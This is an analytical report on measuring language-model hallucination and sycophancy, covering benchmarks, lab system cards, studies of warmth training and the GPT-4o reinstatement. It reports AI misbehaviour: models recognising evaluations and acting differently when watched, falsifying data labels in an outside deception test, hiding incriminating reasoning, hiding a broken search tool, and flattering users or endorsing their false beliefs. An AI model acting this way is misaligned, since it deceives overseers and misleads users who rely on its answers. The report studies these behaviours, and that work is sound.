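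Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page lists a hallucination rate of 11 percent for Carbon. If the revised test keeps the original definitions, the two figures imply that Carbon answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly, 5 percent incorrectly, and 37 percent partially or not at all. Tom's Hardware called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but the Artificial Analysis page lists a rate of 4 percent for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.

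Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on accuracy in mid-November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, came first on both accuracy and the overall index but only 15th on avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Its accuracy was high enough to put it first on the index even though it too often guessed instead of declining to answer.

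Laboratories publish their own measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on factual questions, questions with false premises, and MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. The table gives the results as hugobowne summarizes them in *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

| Anthropic's own measurements | Best earlier Claude model | Claude Mythos Preview |
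|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, correct | about 46% | 70.2% |
| Honest about false premises | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Honest under pressure (MASK) | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Handles missing context honestly | 80.8% | 93.8% |

The model's knowledge improved much more than its handling of false premises. By this measure, it still failed on one in five false-premise questions, like the flu patient's about how many days to take antibiotics. The MASK figures are far above the 46 percent that the best models reached in early 2025, but the two results may not be directly comparable because evasive answers can be scored in more than one way.

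For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors, then checked whether the new model, Astra, made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. By OpenAI's measurement, Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company shows the size of the difference only in a chart.

These conversations are real, which is a strength, but users can report only the mistakes they notice. A patient who believes that antibiotics cure flu won't report an answer that agrees with him. The selection may also favor new models. If people flagged errors made by older models, an equally accurate new model could look better on those conversations because it makes its mistakes in other conversations.

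OpenAI also gave the models tasks that needed a web search, but the search tool was broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention the problem. This test measures honesty more directly than a factual test does, because the failed search gives the model evidence that it hasn't looked anything up.

There is less evidence on sycophancy, and it is mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and hallucinated less, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian article *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models had changed over the years. The study found that the newest models almost never invent references but that the tendency to agree with users had grown. The two findings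 could both be right, since Anthropic compared one model with its predecessor and the Stanford researchers looked at a much longer trend.

An update to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, shows why flattery and accuracy need separate tests. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI changed the model to give shorter, less flattering replies. The new version did worse on all six of OpenAI's own measures of factual error than the version released three weeks earlier, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). The new version still made fewer errors than August's GPT-5.6 Luna.

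The new version of Luna scored 48.2 on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, down from 50.4, and 22.8 on the harder questions, down from 27.2. Its replies were about 12 percent shorter, which gave them fewer chances to satisfy a grading rubric, but brevity alone probably doesn't explain the decline because OpenAI adjusts these scores for length. In the Astra card, the HealthBench deduction is 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. If the same adjustment applies here, the earlier Luna lost about 8.1 points for length and the new one 5.8, so the unadjusted HealthBench score fell by about 4.5 points. OpenAI published no comparison showing how much the flattery decreased, so outsiders can't weigh the lower scores against the update's benefit.

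### What caused a change

Scores from before and after an update can't show which part of training caused a change. The Luna update changed the length and tone of responses together, and either could have affected accuracy. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning.

Finding out whether the reward caused a change in accuracy requires training two copies of the model that differ only in the reward. It is better to train each copy several times, because results can vary even between runs with the same reward. Academic researchers do this with small models. For the largest models, a single extra run is very expensive, and companies rarely publish such comparisons.

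### Long conversations

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test models on one question at a time, and Wei, Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short factual answers carries over even to a single long answer. A conversation gives the model many more chances to fail. If it has a 2 percent chance of giving in each time the flu patient objects, and the objections are independent, its chance of giving in at least once over 20 objections is 33 percent. Real objections aren't independent, since standing firm against one may make the model more or less likely to give in to the next.

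OpenAI uses simulated users to test long conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. A share of 98 percent could still mean that about a third of conversations with 20 model messages contain a failure, if failures are independent. These tests measure safety rather than factual accuracy. A similar test for sycophancy could record the first message in which the model endorses a false claim, which would show how long the model maintains a correction.

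### When the model recognizes a test

Published sycophancy tests use prompts such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure." A model that recognizes this format might resist the suggestion in tests and still agree with real users.

Recent models often mention in their written reasoning that they may be under evaluation. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, saw this in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said that low rates of misbehavior gave no substantial evidence either way about Astra's honesty, because Astra so often mentioned a possible evaluation and because the testing period was short.

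One remedy is to make the test harder to recognize. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' real use and had its new model, Astra, write only the final turn of each conversation. Astra still mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Across all the tasks, Astra received 53 percent fewer serious flags for misbehavior than its predecessor. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a possible evaluation, the reduction was 57 percent.

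This evidence is useful, but it covers only suspicions that the model wrote down. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra could control this reasoning better. If Astra doesn't mention being tested, that is therefore weaker evidence that it suspected nothing than it would have been for its predecessor. Developers could use the same replay method to test for sycophancy, starting from real conversations in which a user said something false.

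### Rankings by human vote

Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn its visitors' votes into ratings of models. The voters write their own prompts, so the test is varied and hard to memorize. But they also judge the replies to their own questions, so an error they miss doesn't lower a model's rating.

Voters' preference for agreement can therefore raise a model's rating. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one agrees with users' false beliefs. If 10 percent of prompts contain such a belief, and the agreeable model wins 80 percent of the votes on those prompts and half of the rest, it wins 53 percent overall. This gives it a lead of about 21 points on the chess-style scale that Arena uses, all of it from agreeing with false beliefs. On a factual test, it would score lower than the other model.

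Users can also notice faults that factual tests miss. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's tests in November 2026, but most of the user feedback that Mowshowitz gathered in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* was negative. People complained that it misread what they wanted, and he thought it was very good at producing output that an automated grader would rate highly. His sample is informal and he has strong opinions about these models. Still, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use language models as graders, and a vote from someone who needed the answer is one of the few checks that doesn't depend on a model's grading.

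## What accuracy costs in user satisfaction and warmth

Developers who make a model more accurate may find that people like it less. Some of this drop can come from side effects, such as less detailed answers or more frequent refusals, but users may also miss having the model agree with them.

### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined personal advice, where a model can flatter someone without stating a false fact. The researchers tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature. On average, the models sided with the forum writers 51 percent of the time. They endorsed the harmful actions in 47 percent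 of the responses that took a clear position.

The requests for advice also came with human replies, from Reddit users and professional columnists. The models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as these people did. In the abstract, Cheng and colleagues write that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", meaning 49 percentage points. The human rate was 39 percent, so a relative increase of 49 percent would put the models at 58 percent. In an earlier version under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list every model's rate. The lowest is 77 percent and the average is about 87, or 48 points above the human rate. (The published paper gives both 48 and 49.) The Decoder also reads the paper's chart as showing percentage points.

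These rates, including the average of 87 percent, leave out replies that took no explicit position, which made up 57 to 86 percent of each model's replies and 68 percent of the human ones. As a share of all replies, explicit endorsements were about 12 percent for humans and 39 percent for GPT-5. Two of the smaller models were roughly level with the humans, but most of the models were clearly more affirming.

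### What affirmation does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum, such as sharing news of a pregnancy at Christmas shortly after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. They read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behavior as either justified or unjustified, and to stay polite and empathetic in both cases.

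The table shows how much the affirming reply changed average ratings compared with the disapproving one. Both ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair covers apologizing, improving the situation and changing one's own behavior.

| Experiment | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
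| Participant's own conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after an affirming one.

Yet people rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the model 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

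The first experiment also compared friendly, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones. Tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt, their willingness to repair the relationship, their ratings of quality, or their intention to return. This suggests that people liked the verdict more than the friendliness, so a gentler tone may not restore the approval lost when a reply corrects them. In the second experiment, participants gave higher ratings to replies they believed a person had written, but affirmation influenced them just as much when they believed the reply came from an AI.

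These results don't isolate the effect of accuracy on user satisfaction. The experiments had no neutral reply, and in the third one the disapproving chatbot blamed users whatever they had done. The researchers had deliberately chosen conflicts in which either side could reasonably be right, so some participants had good reason to dislike its judgment. The imagined conflicts are better evidence, because the disapproving replies to them followed the forum's consensus, and people still preferred the affirming ones.

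In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with an ordinary model, an "objective" version or one of two sycophantic versions, then rated it out of 5. Satisfaction averaged 4.41 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for the objective one, and trust averaged 4.26 and 3.73. The sycophantic versions' scores did not differ significantly from the ordinary model's on either measure. A developer might therefore lose approval by making a model more neutral but gain none by making it more flattering.

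People talked to the objective version at least as much as to the ordinary model, averaging 3.57 exchanges compared with 3.38. But they found it less respectful, so part of their dissatisfaction may come from its manner, which developers could improve without making it agree with users more.

### Training a model to be warm

Training a model to sound warmer might make corrections easier to accept, but it can also change what the model claims, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

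The researchers tested the models on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, depending on the task. On plain questions, warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. Adding personal details or false beliefs to the questions usually widened the gap between the warm and original models, as the next table shows. The rows come from separate statistical analyses, so small differences between them mean little.

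| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user feels down and thinks the earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, mentions the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models identify it as false, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

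The warm models wrote shorter replies, but there was still an increase of 7.0 points after adjusting for length. They generally did as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. The exception was the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

As a further control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the larger models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't seem to have caused the errors by itself. Instructing models to be warm without training them had a weaker and less consistent effect, though accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

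The rewriting may have changed the content of the messages as well as their tone. In their preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report instructing GPT-4o to preserve every fact but also to provide "sincere reassurance and encouragement". Reassurance often contains a claim, such as that the flu patient will be fine. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten messages and could have missed small changes of this kind.

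### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that fine-tuning itself causes much of the decline in accuracy. They trained three models on nearly 16,000 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

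| Test and model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 (8B) | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 (8B) | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 35% | 44% |

In Shi and colleagues' study, training on the original replies reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA at least as much as training on the warm ones. This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for every error after such training, especially in small models. But it doesn't explain why cold training did so little harm in the larger models Ibrahim and colleagues tested. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and reduced TruthfulQA to a choice between two options, which gives a warm model little opportunity to soften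 a correction.

Their second experiment gives some evidence against making every answer warm. They collected 4,803 prompts similar to those in their tests and had GPT-4o answer each one twice, once warmly and once in a tone that depended on the subject. The tone in the second set was direct for mathematics, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm for prompts that invite sycophancy, and warm for emotional support.

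Training on the all-warm set lowered honesty under pressure, measured with MASK, from 50 to 27 percent for Llama, from 31 to 22 percent for Qwen3 and from 68 to 55 percent for DeepSeek-R1. After training on the set with varied tones, the scores were 42 percent for Llama, 51 percent for Qwen3 and 62 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Both sets used the same prompts, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap between them. However, the test had only 125 questions, and the 7-point difference between the two sets for DeepSeek-R1 could easily be chance.

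Varying the tone reduced sycophancy much less. At best, Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7 to 9.6 percent.

### Training for kind corrections

Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that making a sycophantic model sound colder won't remove its effect on people's judgment, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that making an accurate model sound warmer can introduce errors. A writer can change tone without changing content, but a model that learns from examples may not keep the two separate. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that people often tell white lies or soften the truth when they speak warmly, so a model that learns to sound warm also learns to do this.

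Varying the tone, as Shi and colleagues do, doesn't fully solve this problem, because they use a firm tone for the prompts most likely to need a correction. The approach also made the models less comforting. When they applied it to the larger set of conversations, all three models scored lower on a counseling test than before training. Llama's score, for instance, fell from 3.47 to 3.36, while warm training raised it to 4.28.

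A more direct method would train on corrections that are both kind and true. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, shows how to construct such examples. A model wrote two replies to each of 50 requests for advice. The replies had the same sympathetic opening and reasoning, but one ended with the conclusion the facts supported and the other sided with the user. In another example, a warm reply acknowledged that an awkward situation at work felt awful, then told the user that promising someone a job without a written offer had caused real harm. The scorer from ELEPHANT, the earlier test of sycophancy in personal advice, flagged this reply as sycophantic, but the *FIGS* judge did not.

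Developers could use such pairs as preference data. If the reward model scores an answer by adding a warmth term and a content term, the warmth terms cancel when both answers are equally warm, so the label trains only the content term. For the flu patient, one pair could compare a sympathetic correction with an equally sympathetic endorsement. A second could compare the sympathetic correction with a blunt one, so that the model also learns to prefer kindness when the facts are the same.

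Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on honest disagreement by people who are good at it, such as skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would work. The way a developer combines the two rewards could matter a good deal. Let z be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let w be a warmth score from 0 to 1. Two possible rewards are

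$$R_{\text{sum}} = z + 0.5\,w, \qquad R_{\text{gated}} = z\,(1 + 0.5\,w)$$

Both rewards score any correct answer higher than any wrong one. But if every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the first reward gives the warmest one the highest score, so the model learns to be most comforting about the things it gets wrong. The second reward gives them all 0, so the model learns nothing from that group.

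### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was much less sycophantic by the company's measurements. Many users were angry. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of the model's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal and a warmer personality for GPT-5 that would be "not as annoying", according to Futurism's *To the Curb*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath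 (2025) that the decision to stop offering GPT-4o was "a miss" (*ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

OpenAI's reinstatement of GPT-4o shows that a company can face strong pressure to bring back a model people find comforting, even when it considers the replacement better. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers were canceling their subscriptions. But users had other complaints too. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) focuses on the new system that chose which model would answer, and OpenAI also raised usage limits in response. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o may have missed its kindness, its agreement or its familiarity, and we can't tell from the protests how much each contributed.

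Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to return. They doubt that market forces will fix the problem and propose that regulators require tests for sycophancy before a model is released. Developers do face some pressure to reduce it. OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o a few months earlier, after public complaints. But users are unlikely to complain about flattery they don't notice. In Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, participants were about equally likely to describe the affirming chatbot and the disapproving one as objective or unbiased.

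### When accuracy might win users back

People gave most of these ratings soon after reading a reply or finishing a conversation. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment showed that satisfaction can fall once people learn the outcome. People may take longer to discover that personal advice was bad. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologize to a friend, for example, might blame the friend for the damage and continue to trust the chatbot.

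*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* concerns everyday tasks, and Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts. People who use a model at work may have different preferences. A pharmacist who checks doses with a model has reason to value a correction, because a mistake could harm a patient and the pharmacist would be responsible. We can't infer from the ratings of people discussing their relationships that this pharmacist also wants an agreeable model.

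A comforting chatbot can also do harm that users' satisfaction with it doesn't measure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks and found the effect described in its title. A company that measured only how much customers liked its product would miss this harm, and could profit from it if people turned to the chatbot instead of their friends.

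### The case for comfort

Users sometimes ask for comfort. A person whose father has just died may want company and a chance to talk, and a reply full of facts about grief would be accurate but unhelpful. The Reddit user who valued GPT-4o while depressed described a benefit that tests of factual accuracy don't measure.

Reassurance can be the most accurate answer. Suppose a healthy young adult with ordinary flu symptoms asks, "Am I going to die?" Answering "That's very unlikely" and then listing the warning signs that call for a doctor conveys the risk better than a long list of rare complications. Every item on that longer list might be true, but reading it could leave the patient far too afraid.

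Hedging can also do harm. Someone with crushing chest pain needs clear advice to call an ambulance, not a discussion of how uncertain the diagnosis is. The model may be unsure of the cause and still be right to sound certain about what to do, because waiting could be fatal and a false alarm does much less harm.

People may also reasonably choose not to hear something yet. A patient newly diagnosed with cancer might ask about the next appointment and not want survival statistics that day. Leaving them out respects that choice, provided the model gives them honestly when asked and doesn't imply the outlook is better than it is.

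Users are the best judges of tone, and often of how much detail they want and when. They have less right to decide which facts a model will affirm, partly because other people can bear the consequences. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the person waiting for an apology had no say in how the chatbot advised the user. A flu patient who takes leftover antibiotics can contribute to drug resistance, which harms other people.

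The organization that deploys a model can choose its defaults, such as a gentle tone in a bereavement service or mandatory safety warnings in a clinic. Developers can offer a choice of personalities, as long as they check that a warmer one doesn't cause more errors. They could test the model on the same factual questions with each personality, including questions from users who are sad and mistaken, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did worst on those.
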